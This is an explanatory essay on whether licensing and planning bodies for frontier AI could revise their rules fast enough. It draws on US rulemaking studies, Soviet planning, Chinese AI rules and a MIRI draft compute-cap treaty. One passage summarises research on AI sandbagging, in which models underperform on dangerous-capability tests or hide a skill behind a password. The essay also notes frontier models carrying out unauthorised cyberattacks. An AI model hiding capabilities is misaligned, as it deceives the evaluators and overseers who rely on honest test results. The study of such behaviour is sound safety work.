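# Can licensing and planning bodies for frontier AI keep up with change?

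## What are licensing and planning bodies for frontier AI, and why might they become rigid?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, some of those companies' leaders, along with researchers and legislators, have asked governments to decide in advance which models developers may train or release. Most of their proposals involve a licensing body, an authority whose permission a developer needs before it starts an activity or releases a product. Some also involve a planning body, an authority that sets quantities, pace or direction for a whole sector, for instance by capping the computation that any developer may use for training. The usual objection to both is that they would fix their rules early and revise them too slowly to keep them suited to the technology.

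### What a licence adds

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the use of radio spectrum, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he says a licence both shuts out everyone without one and puts duties on its holders. One of his examples is an English statute of 1552 under which an alehouse landlord needed permission to open and in return had to answer for disorder on the premises.

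Weaker forms of regulation give an authority no power to exclude developers. Under a registration rule, a developer tells the authority that it is training a large model and then continues. Under a disclosure duty, it also hands over or publishes information such as test results. Penalties have more force, but the authority can impose them only after someone has broken a rule or caused harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, works mainly in this way and would not require permission to release a model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

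If the regulator does nothing, a developer who needs a licence has to wait, whereas one who faces only penalties can go ahead. Outdated rules therefore matter more under licensing. They can miss a new danger under any system, but under licensing they can also hold up a safe model because it does not fit the categories on the application form.

### Who would hold the power

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, would create a licensing body and bar developers from releasing advanced models without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The draft SAFE AI Act would give a planning power to a centre in the Commerce Department, which could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing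 them. An industry-funded standards body is a private organisation that tests or polices the companies that pay for it, usually under government oversight. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the body that polices Wall Street brokers.

One organisation can combine these functions. The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release. TechCentral reports that under the Hassabis plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but that he wants to make passing the tests a condition of deployment in the United States once they have been shown to work. His standards body would then in effect be a licensing body.

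A licence can also attach to a company instead of a model. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework that would require AI companies to have a public charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) puts the reapproval interval at ten years, more than twice as long as ChatGPT had existed when she released the framework.

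As of December 2026, no American statute has created any of these bodies. The accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and new legislation will be hard to pass, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The federal centre that tests new models, which is the most likely to become a licensing body, had funding of $10 million a year and no permanent director in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

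### The 2023 licensing proposal

Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, brought licensing to wide attention in 2023 when he asked Congress for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the version of the idea that much of the later debate has used. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and authorship did not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

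Their case rests on three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and developers may not notice them until after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Capabilities also spread, and a regulator who steps in after a model has leaked cannot recall it. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model), and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

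The paper concludes from this that a regulator needs three things: a process for setting safety standards, information about what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing is the most demanding way to make them comply. Less demanding options include voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that can issue fines.

They describe licences at two stages. A deployment licence would work much as drug approval does. The developer shows that the model meets a set of safety standards, receives permission to release it widely, and keeps that permission for as long as it goes on meeting them. A development licence would come earlier, before or during training, and could require security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The authors give several reasons for wanting the second as well as the first. Thieves can take a model before its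 release. Companies use models internally, and test them on outside workers, well before any launch. Some models may never go on general release at all, yet still do consequential work inside the company. There are precedents for control at this stage: experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess the people who have access and submit to inspection. (The second scheme goes by the name of registration, but it does much of the work of a licence.)

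*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) adds a licensing stage for hardware, before those for training and release. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centres where it allows frontier training, OpenAI would hold another to train a model there, and OpenAI would apply again to release the model.

Anderljung and colleagues did not call for all this at once. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified, but Associated Press now describes frontier models that have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the 2023 models had not done. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that premature rules could become rigid while understanding of the technology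 was still at an early stage. They made it a priority to update the requirements regularly, using technical expertise, but left open how a regulator would do this.

### Three ways to write the same rule

How quickly a licence becomes outdated depends a good deal on the kind of rule it is based on. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they apply to a company's planning, its actions, or the results. The theft of model weights is a useful example, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

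A prescriptive rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, applies to the acting stage and specifies what the developer must do or build. Smith suggests measures that such a rule could include: secure facilities and hardware, controls on who can access the model, a programme against insider threats, and chip-level protection for the weights. A strict version would name the approved hardware and the number of staff with access. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. But the rule would reflect what defenders knew when it was drafted, and a developer who found a better protection would still have to install the old one.

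Under a performance-based rule, the regulator sets the result and the developer chooses how to achieve it. For model weights, the result might be that a team of hired attackers fails to steal them within a stated budget and number of weeks. The FCC regulates gadgets this way. Wheeler's favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that had to meet limits on its radio emissions, whatever was inside it. Weight theft is harder to measure than radio emissions because a careful thief may leave no trace, so the regulator has to measure the result of a staged attack instead. That test also becomes outdated, because once real attackers are more capable than the hired ones, passing it is little evidence that the weights are secure.

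A management-based rule governs the planning stage. The developer itself must work out how someone might steal the weights, then choose and test controls, keep records, and correct the plan when a control fails. American meat and poultry plants follow rules of this type, which the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Each plant reviews its process step by step, finds the points where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and writes down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. Inspectors may look at the plan and the records, but the plant does not need their approval in advance. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties support similar bills for AI, which would require frontier developers to set up their own risk frameworks.

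Coglianese and Lazer find that management-based rules suit industries where companies differ and regulators cannot easily observe the results. Weight theft clearly meets the second condition. It meets the first only in part, because few companies train frontier models, although some own their data centres and others rent them. The wording of a management-based rule rarely becomes outdated, because companies can change their plans while the duty to plan stays the same. But someone at the agency has to judge whether each year's plan is any good, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that "good management" is an ambiguous standard to enforce.

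Regulators must also choose how specific to make their rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, to specific rules, such as an instruction to use a particular training method. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles under close supervision and moving toward rules as knowledge accumulates. It acknowledges that this advice rests on assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Anyone who doubts that regulators can judge those practices well has reason to want specific rules sooner.

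### Where a requirement sits

The same requirement can be set at several levels of a legal regime, each with its own procedure for change. The table continues the example of weight theft, using the usual American procedures.

| Layer | What it might contain | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A general duty to protect frontier models from theft | The legislature passes an amending law |
| Regulation | The kinds of attacker that every developer must withstand | The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court |
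| Technical standard or guidance | Test methods and recommended controls | A standards committee agrees a new edition, or the agency reissues its guidance |
| Licence condition | A deadline for one developer to fix a weakness in one data centre | The regulator amends that licence, usually after hearing from the holder |

Meat inspection shows how regulations and guidance can change while a duty set by statute stays in place. Statutes dating back to the early twentieth century require government inspectors to be present in meat plants continuously and to check carcasses by sight and smell. Later the greater worry became microbes, which are hard to detect that way. The Department of Agriculture was able to respond with a regulation in 1996, and regulators produced non-binding guides to accompany it. But the department could not end the older inspections, because Congress had required them,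 so it added the new system on top.

Drafters should put lasting duties in the statute and details likely to change in lower-level rules. They can easily get this wrong by naming one dated edition of a technical standard in a regulation. Developers then have to follow that edition until the agency amends the regulation, however often the committee updates the standard.

### The objection in three parts

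People who call licensing rigid usually make several claims at once. Any one of them could be true without the others, and the remedies differ. A fixed timetable for review may help with delay, but it does little to help a regulator that has learned nothing since the last review. A broadly worded rule may need few revisions.

One claim is that the rules are too specific, because regulators write them when they know least and base the details on that year's models. Whether this makes a regime rigid depends partly on how long a requirement written for one generation of models still makes sense for later ones. It also depends partly on drafting, since a regime can keep its details in layers of rules that are easy to change.

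The claim about slowness concerns how revision lag, the time from the start of a review to the date a changed rule takes effect, compares with the time between generations of models. Scholars of administrative law use the term "ossification" for the idea that procedure and litigation make agencies slow to issue and revise rules. Smith thinks speed may be the most important attribute for an AI regulator. Even the first set of rules takes time to arrive. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft's biggest problem to be that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Speed is not enough, however, because rules can change in ways that benefit licence holders. Wheeler recalls that broadcast licences once carried duties to promote fairness and a diversity of voices, and that those duties eroded at the industry's urging.

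The claim that a central body learns too little is the hardest to settle. Expertise in machine learning is mostly in companies and universities, as Smith notes, so a licensing body depends heavily on what applicants choose to show it. The harm from approving a dangerous model may come to light, but nobody finds out when the body refuses a safe one. If every developer has to follow the same practice, the regulator also can't compare that practice with alternatives. This problem is worse for a planning body that caps the pace of the whole industry, because no uncapped developer is left for comparison.

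Anderljung and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that overseeing development would let a regulator see things it otherwise could not and so adapt its rules faster. Both views could be right, since a licensing body might learn a great deal about the developers it supervises but very little about the methods its rules had kept them from trying.

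## Do regulators leave old rules unchanged?

American scholars of administrative law have argued for more than thirty years about whether regulators leave old rules unchanged, mostly using the term "ossification". The term came from Donald Elliott, who served as general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and used it at a Duke University conference in 1990 to describe how slow rulemaking had become. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, the law professor Thomas McGarity (1992) argued that rulemaking now required so many extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that agencies were beginning to look for ways around it.

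### Why a finished rule is expensive to reopen

Under the basic American procedure for making a regulation, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments, and issues a final rule with an explanation. Lawyers call this notice and comment. The agency usually has to repeat this process to change the rule, so whatever makes rules hard to write also makes them hard to revise.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) sets out McGarity's account before testing it. The agency first has to assemble a record of the evidence and the comments it has received. McGarity called assembling this record and drafting the explanation a "Herculean effort", which he thought might take more time than any other part of the process. Congress also requires analyses of a rule's effects on small businesses, the paperwork it will create and sometimes its effects on the environment. For major rules,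 the White House wants a cost-benefit analysis, which McGarity reported could cost more than $2 million and take one person a year or more. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews draft rules for the president, may then object to the result, so officials working on an early draft cannot know which of their solutions will survive.

In the early 1970s, federal judges began to take what they called a "hard look" at agency decisions. They expected detailed explanations, proof that the agency had considered alternatives, and strong reasons for any departure from an earlier decision. An agency that changes a rule therefore has to explain why it no longer believes what it said the first time. Most scholars think the Supreme Court endorsed a version of this approach in 1983, when it reviewed the Reagan administration's decision to rescind a car-safety rule.

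Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued that an agency will not make many rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, with only an even chance of winning in court. It has even less reason to reopen a rule that has already survived this process.

### How long ordinary rules take

The best-known figures supporting the thesis come from workplace safety. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took more than seven years on average to develop and issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. OSHA also spent years on a workplace ergonomics standard that ultimately failed.

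Car safety is the other standard example. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the federal car-safety agency had lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over its recalls. In response, the agency largely stopped writing rules in advance and instead ordered recalls after defects had appeared.

Yackee and Yackee object that scholars have generalised from memorable cases like these to rulemaking as a whole. They therefore counted every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. They found 2,792 proposals and tried to match each one to a final rule. Interior's agencies regulate endangered species, grazing, mining and demonstrations in national parks, among much else. The main ones existed throughout the period, whereas OSHA and the EPA date only from 1970 and so offer little basis for comparing rulemaking before and after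 the mid-1970s. If McGarity was right, Interior should have proposed fewer rules after about 1975, abandoned more of them and taken longer over the rest.

The Interior Department's average yearly output of both proposed and final rules in fact rose by over half, and its busiest year was 1988. Output fell at some of its agencies, including the Bureau of Indian Affairs, but Yackee and Yackee attributed this mainly to shrinking budgets and declining interest in Congress. The department also finalized almost the same share of its proposals as before. Yackee and Yackee found the change McGarity had described only in the speed of rulemaking.

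| Interior Department rules | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | About 89% | About 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year of the proposal | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

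Whether the later figures are bad depends on the standard used. Yackee and Yackee based theirs on McGarity's own examples and treated rulemaking as ossified if most rules took more than two years. Interior's rulemaking was clearly not ossified by that standard. Only 17 of its rules took five years or more, and none took ten. Yackee and Yackee also suspect that the early rules were quick partly because agencies explained so little. A 1959 national parks rule covered public comments in one sentence, which left it unclear whether anyone had submitted any. In 1986, the Park Service wrote nearly 6,000 words about comments on signs and structures in a single Washington park.

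Other studies that Yackee and Yackee review also cast doubt on the thesis. In an earlier study of rules from across the federal government between 1983 and 2006, they found that rules subject to White House review and similar requirements did not take significantly longer than other rules. William Jordan followed 61 rules that the main federal appeals court for regulatory cases sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. In all but five cases, the agency later achieved at least part of its original aim, often by explaining the same rule better. Connor Raso looked for signs that agencies were issuing guidance to avoid making rules, and found on average only eight significant guidance documents for every hundred rules across five agencies.

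These results weaken the thesis considerably but don't refute it. Yackee and Yackee measure only the time after an agency publishes its proposal, and much of the burden that McGarity describes comes before then. GAO's figures for OSHA do include the earlier development work. Also, no one can count the proposals that agencies never made because they expected trouble.

Interior's average also covers rules that moved at different speeds. Between 1974 and 1990, its Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60 percent of its endangered-species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all of its other rules. Some of the endangered-species rules depended on complex scientific evidence and were politically contentious. A rule on dangerous capabilities in frontier models would probably resemble those.

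### What happened to 183 finished rules

Counting new rules reveals little about what happens to them later. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) instead tracked rules after they were finished. It provides some of the best evidence that agencies do revise their rules, and one of its four authors was McGarity, the best-known proponent of ossification.

The team started from the common view that an agency has little incentive to revisit a rule after the work of making it. They examined sets of rules at three agencies: OSHA's worker-safety standards, the FCC's technical broadcasting rules, and the EPA's standards for toxic air pollutants and rules requiring companies to test chemicals. For each original rule, or "parent", they searched the official record for every later final rule that modified it, added to it or withdrew part of it. They recorded what each revision did,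 whether the public could comment and what reason the agency gave.

They found 462 revisions to 183 parent rules, about two and a half per parent. The agencies had revised 73 percent of the parents at least once. The EPA had revised almost 90 percent of its rules, and OSHA and the FCC a little over half of theirs. In the most extreme case, OSHA's revisions to a single rule made 189 changes and filled 361 pages. The overall rate may be too low, because nearly half of the OSHA and FCC "parents" were themselves revisions of older rules. But the team chose these programmes deliberately instead of sampling rules at random, so the 73 percent may not hold for American regulation in general.

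The revisions in this count vary widely in importance. One OSHA correction changed "of" to "or" in a table. Another changed "should" to "shall" in a safety rule for concrete construction, which apparently turned a recommendation into a legal duty. Fairly substantial amendments were the largest group of revisions, and corrections were the second largest.

Many revisions only postponed requirements. Roughly a quarter of OSHA's revisions were stays, which suspend all or part of a rule, and three-quarters of the EPA's changes to chemical-testing rules gave companies longer to comply. OSHA stayed one part of its formaldehyde standard eight times in three years while it settled a dispute with the White House over paperwork. These delays count as revisions, but they gave workers and the public no new protection.

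Agencies made many of these changes without notice and comment. The law lets them skip it for "good cause", for example when a change is too minor to interest the public. Wagner and colleagues report that one-third of revisions went through the full procedure, though a table in their draft that covers selected kinds of revision implies slightly more than half. Minor changes can add up. The EPA revised one chemical-testing rule five times in six years without inviting comments, and although each change looked small, the team judged the combined effect significant.

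Agencies usually gave their own reasons for the revisions, such as enforcement problems. The next most common prompt was pressure from interest groups, through informal contacts or formal petitions. The team suspects that many of the agencies' own reasons are hard to separate from outside pressure, which can range from a friendly suggestion to a demand backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Presidents had little visible influence, and OSHA's revisions did not increase sharply after a change of administration. Courts prompted few revisions overall but had a part in four of the six OSHA and FCC rules the team studied closely.

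Formal orders to look back at old rules accounted for less than 1 percent of revisions, by the team's count. (They also credit some of the air-pollution revisions to a review that Congress had scheduled, which is hard to square with that figure.)

### Small repairs and changes of approach

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than their titles suggest. An agency that finds the full procedure burdensome will look for easier ways to keep a rule workable, such as correcting its wording, extending deadlines and suspending the parts that cause most trouble. Much of what Wagner and colleagues observed was revision of this kind. McGarity had warned in 1992 that agencies were turning to methods that gave the public less say, and some of these revisions fit his description.

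Between a third and a half of the revisions went through notice and comment, and some of those were substantial. An agency could not have made them if it were as stuck with its old rules as the strongest versions of the thesis suggest.

Rules are harder to update when their whole approach has become outdated. In 1970, the FCC restricted the major television networks' ownership and control of syndicated shows because it believed a few networks dominated broadcasting. Satellite television, cable and new networks then undermined that theory. The FCC tried a compromise in 1991, a court threw it out in 1992, and in 1993 the commission removed nearly all the restrictions, 23 years after imposing them. Wagner and colleagues think revisions like this, prompted by an upheaval in an industry or its politics, are relatively rare but can produce the most noteworthy changes.

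Neither team measured how long such changes take. Yackee and Yackee timed new rules and revisions together, and only from the proposal onward. Wagner and colleagues counted revisions but didn't time them. The claim that agencies are slow to change their approach therefore rests mainly on OSHA's averages and on individual cases such as the network rule. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that agencies often repair their rules.

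Frequent repairs to rules are also biased toward companies, because someone has to ask for most of them. Companies bear the cost of a rule every day and can pay people to complain about it, while the people it protects may not know it exists. Almost all the requests to change the EPA's chemical-testing rules came from the regulated companies, usually informally, such as by letter or fax. The public generally learned of the changes after they had been agreed, and the EPA often printed only the new wording, without the old wording or a reason for the change. In its rules on cleaning solvents, a decade of extensions and exemptions steadily reduced the protection the original rule had offered.

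The bias was weaker where other organised groups were watching. Wagner and colleagues found some diversity of outside views on the record for 63 percent of the FCC's revisions. Most of these revisions had gone through notice and comment, and for the rest the views came mainly from petitions. Labour groups went to court over two of the three OSHA rules that the team examined in detail. Both agencies also explained their changes much more clearly than the EPA did, and the team suggests this may be because rival groups were scrutinising them.

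Accidents can also prompt regulators to update old rules. OSHA tightened its rules on concrete construction after a series of fatal incidents on building sites. But this feedback comes only after people have died, which makes it a poor way to learn about the large-scale harms that licensing frontier models is supposed to prevent.

### What a new AI licensing agency could expect

A body like the one the MONITOR Act would create, working under ordinary American procedure, would probably revise its rules often from the start. The EPA wrote both of its sets of rules under deadlines that courts could enforce, and it had the highest revision rates. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the hurry led to mistakes, though their data offer only some support. Congress might well set similar deadlines for AI rules, since few people want to wait years for the first ones. Developers could then expect a run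 of corrections, clarified definitions and postponed deadlines.

Replacing a central part of the regime would take much longer. Suppose the agency had required licences above a certain amount of training computation and later concluded that computation was the wrong thing to measure. It would have to gather new evidence, justify departing from its earlier reasoning, pass White House review and defend the result against companies that can afford very good lawyers. At the pace of Interior's later years, it would probably publish the final rule within two years of the proposal, plus the time needed to prepare the proposal. At OSHA's average pace, a standard begun in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would not appear before the end of 2029. OSHA seems the better guide, because its standards also depend on contested technical evidence and face organised opponents.

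Unlike many rule-writers, the agency could adjust the conditions of individual licences and leave the general rule as it was, much as the car-safety agency turned to recalls. With only a few developers to supervise, it might prefer to work this way most of the time. The published rules could then stay the same while the actual requirements changed. But outsiders would have trouble following those changes, as they did with the EPA's chemical-testing rules, and smaller companies might not know what they had to do to get a licence.

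Some outdated rules would also get attention sooner than others. A developer that cannot release a model because its design does not fit the rules has a strong reason to petition at once, and it will bring evidence. A rule that fails to cover a new danger gives developers no such reason, so its revision depends on the agency's own staff, on outside groups with enough expertise to notice the gap, or on an accident. A pointless requirement that all existing licence holders have already met may be the least likely to draw complaints, because it now mostly delays their future competitors, who may not yet have anyone to lobby for them.

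## Does central control make a body slow to learn?

American agencies learn about bad rules mostly from the companies that have to follow them. A body that set the pace of AI development would likewise hear from the companies it regulated, but it would also have to decide how much training is safe, what people lose when it forbids any more, and when either answer has changed. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether a central authority could know enough to make choices like these, though they usually had socialist economies in mind.

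### Hayek's argument

Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central planning in a 1945 article, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that no person or office knows everyone's resources and wants. A planner who did could simply calculate the best use of the resources. Much of this knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, can make a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and those steamers change from month to month. Officials cannot gather this knowledge as statistics, because adding things up means ignoring differences in place and quality that may determine what someone should do.

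Hayek argued that prices let people adjust to changes they know little about. When a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most never learn why. A planner would have to find out about the failure and then work out which manufacturers could best do without tin.

A body that capped AI training would have a much smaller job, because it would set a limit and leave developers to decide what to build within it. Hayek also accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that someone would still have to choose them. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is roughly a question of scientific knowledge.

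Other parts of Hayek's argument do apply to frontier AI. Developers learn things during training that are local and soon out of date, such as which new method has begun to work, and they keep much of it secret. Setting a sensible cap also requires knowing what it would prevent. The people who would have gained from a more capable model are scattered across hospitals, farms and software companies, and they can't report a use they never had the chance to try. Leaving the planning to an organised industry would not have satisfied Hayek, who thought this amounted to monopoly. Hassabis's suggestion that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown comes close to this kind of planning.

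### What Soviet factories did with new ideas

The American economist Joseph Berliner studied Soviet managers for decades, at first by interviewing people who had left the country. In *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), he asked why they so often avoided new products and methods. A manager's bonus depended mainly on meeting the current plan. Changing a production line meant losing output and finding new suppliers, in an economy where supplies were already unreliable. Officials set prices largely from costs, so a successful innovation earned the factory little. A factory that kept making the old product lost nothing, because no rival could take its customers. Berliner called this threat from rivals the "invisible foot" of competition, which works alongside the invisible hand.

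The Hungarian economist János Kornai put more weight on how rarely bad decisions drove socialist factories out of business, since governments usually rescued those that lost money. In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), he listed the major civilian innovations since the Russian Revolution and found that almost all came from capitalist countries, with synthetic rubber as the Soviet exception. He argued that socialist economies lacked competition, large rewards, uncommitted capital and the freedom to try many things and abandon most of them. The comparison is crude, since the socialist countries were poorer and put much of their best research into weapons, but those differences probably don't explain so wide a gap.

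Soviet planners did revise their numbers. Eugène Zaleski compared plans with results in *Stalinist Planning for Economic Growth* (1980) and found that officials altered the plans so often that he preferred to call the economy centrally managed rather than centrally planned. Replacing the method was harder. A 1965 reform tried to judge factories by sales and profit instead of gross output, but it had largely faded by the early 1970s. American agencies follow a milder version of the same pattern, making many repairs but few changes of approach.

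Most of the causes that Berliner and Kornai identified would be absent under AI licensing. Developers would still be private companies that compete for customers, keep their profits and can fail. The parallel is closer if a cap or a costly licence keeps new companies out, because existing companies then risk less by not innovating.

### The ratchet

Soviet planners knew less about a factory than its manager did, so they tended to base each new target on the last result. A manager who beat the target therefore got a higher one. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it leads managers to hide what their factories can do.

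Suppose a factory can make 120 machines in a normal year and 110 when supplies run short, as they do in year 2. The manager gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target and 20 roubles for each machine above it. The first target is 100, and each later target equals the previous year's output.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open manager: target | 100 | 120 | 110 | |
| Open manager: output | 120 | 110 | 120 | 350 |
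| Open manager: bonus | 1,400 | 0 | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| Cautious manager: target | 100 | 102 | 104 | |
| Cautious manager: output | 102 | 104 | 106 | 312 |
| Cautious manager: bonus | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 3,120 |

The cautious manager makes 38 fewer machines and earns 520 roubles more. The planner has three years of figures suggesting that the factory can make about 106.

Martin Weitzman worked out the general case in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, the planner moves each new target by a fraction λ of the gap between the last output and the last target, and the manager discounts future income at a yearly rate r. A bonus of b for an extra unit is worth only b × r/(r + λ) to the manager, because the extra unit also raises later targets. In the example λ is 1, so if r is 10 percent, the bonus of 20 roubles is worth less than 2 roubles.

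An AI developer facing limits on capability would also have reasons to hide things, but not always these reasons. If a law bans the release of any model above a fixed score on a test of dangerous skills, the developer has an ordinary temptation to cheat to get a low score, but this year's score doesn't affect next year's limit. A ratchet occurs only if the regulator resets the rules based on results, for instance by requiring everyone to match the best safeguard any developer has achieved. A company that found an expensive new safeguard might then keep quiet about it, unless it expected the new rule to hurt its rivals more. Limits on growth, which the draft SAFE AI Act would allow, could even reverse the incentive, because a developer that may improve only by a set percentage on its last model gains from a high score for that model.

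Hiding a capability is technically possible. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones, and they trained other models to conceal a skill until someone entered a password. But unlike Soviet managers, developers want customers and investors to know how good their models are, so they would find it hard to conceal general ability. A narrow skill that few customers need, such as breaking into computer networks, would be easier to hide.

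### Central bodies that revised quickly

China's central regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has wide powers over AI and has changed its rules faster than most democracies have written theirs. It and other ministries have issued a series of narrow rules, each for one kind of service.

| Subject of the Chinese rule | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 |
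| "Deep synthesis", such as deepfakes | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| Generative AI services (interim measures) | July 2023 | August 2023 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | March 2025 | September 2025 |

China's deep synthesis rule came out five days before ChatGPT, and almost at once it looked too narrow. By April 2023 the regulator had published a draft for generative AI. Companies and scholars objected, and the July version was noticeably looser. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas the final measures ask providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The regulator also exempted systems not offered to the Chinese public, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. The measures took effect about four months after the draft appeared. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank,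 writes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that when officials find a rule inadequate, they issue another to fill the gaps, and they reuse tools such as the registry of algorithms.

This is good evidence that a central body need not be slow. The regulator also works as a licensing body in practice, since companies such as Baidu waited for official approval before opening their chatbots to the public in August 2023. But it can move fast partly because Chinese courts are weak and rarely challenge a ministry's rules. It was also dealing mostly with content, which an official can check by reading the output, while a hidden ability to help with weapons is harder to inspect.

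After the Second World War, France tried a gentler kind of central control. Jean Monnet's planning office, set up in 1946, brought employers, trade unionists and officials together in commissions to agree on targets, beginning with basic industries such as coal, steel and electricity. Economists call this indicative planning because most private firms had no legal duty to meet the targets. The state could still influence them through credit and the industries it owned. When events made the plan for 1958 to 1961 out of date, the government replaced the remainder with an interim plan. Economists still disagree about how much the plans contributed to French growth.

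French firms had less reason than Soviet managers to hide their capacity, because French planners did not turn honest forecasts into orders. This advantage is hard to keep for AI. A planning body that wants to stop a developer from going too fast has to set a binding limit, and the developer can then gain by leaving things out of its reports.

### Compute caps and pauses

The most detailed proposal for planning AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would be led by the United States and China and might last for decades. The treaty measures training computation in floating-point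 operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |

The ban would start slightly below the level of computation that developers of near-frontier models had reached by August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so they use computation as a proxy.

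Scher and colleagues expect the treaty's computation thresholds to need changing. By the estimate they use, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year, so a fixed cap would allow steadily more capable models. The head of the treaty's technical body could therefore change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. Scher and colleagues kept the council small to make the treaty easier to modify. International limits can change with the evidence, as the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals have done, but under this treaty one government could restore an outdated cap by withholding its consent.

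The draft treaty also contains something close to a Soviet ratchet. Inspectors would monitor medium-sized training runs partly to track progress in algorithms, so that the technical body could adjust the caps. A laboratory that learned to get twice as much from the same computation would give that body a reason to halve the limit, so the laboratory would have a reason to keep the discovery quiet. It would have another reason because the treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable.

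Scher and colleagues rely on intrusive inspection to deal with this kind of concealment. Developers would hand over their training code and data before any monitored run, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspectors who could read the code would know far more than a planner reading a factory's reports. They might still fail to recognise a promising idea, and researchers could test one in runs too small to need approval. An approved list also puts the technical body in the position Hayek warned about, because it must judge methods that almost nobody has tried.

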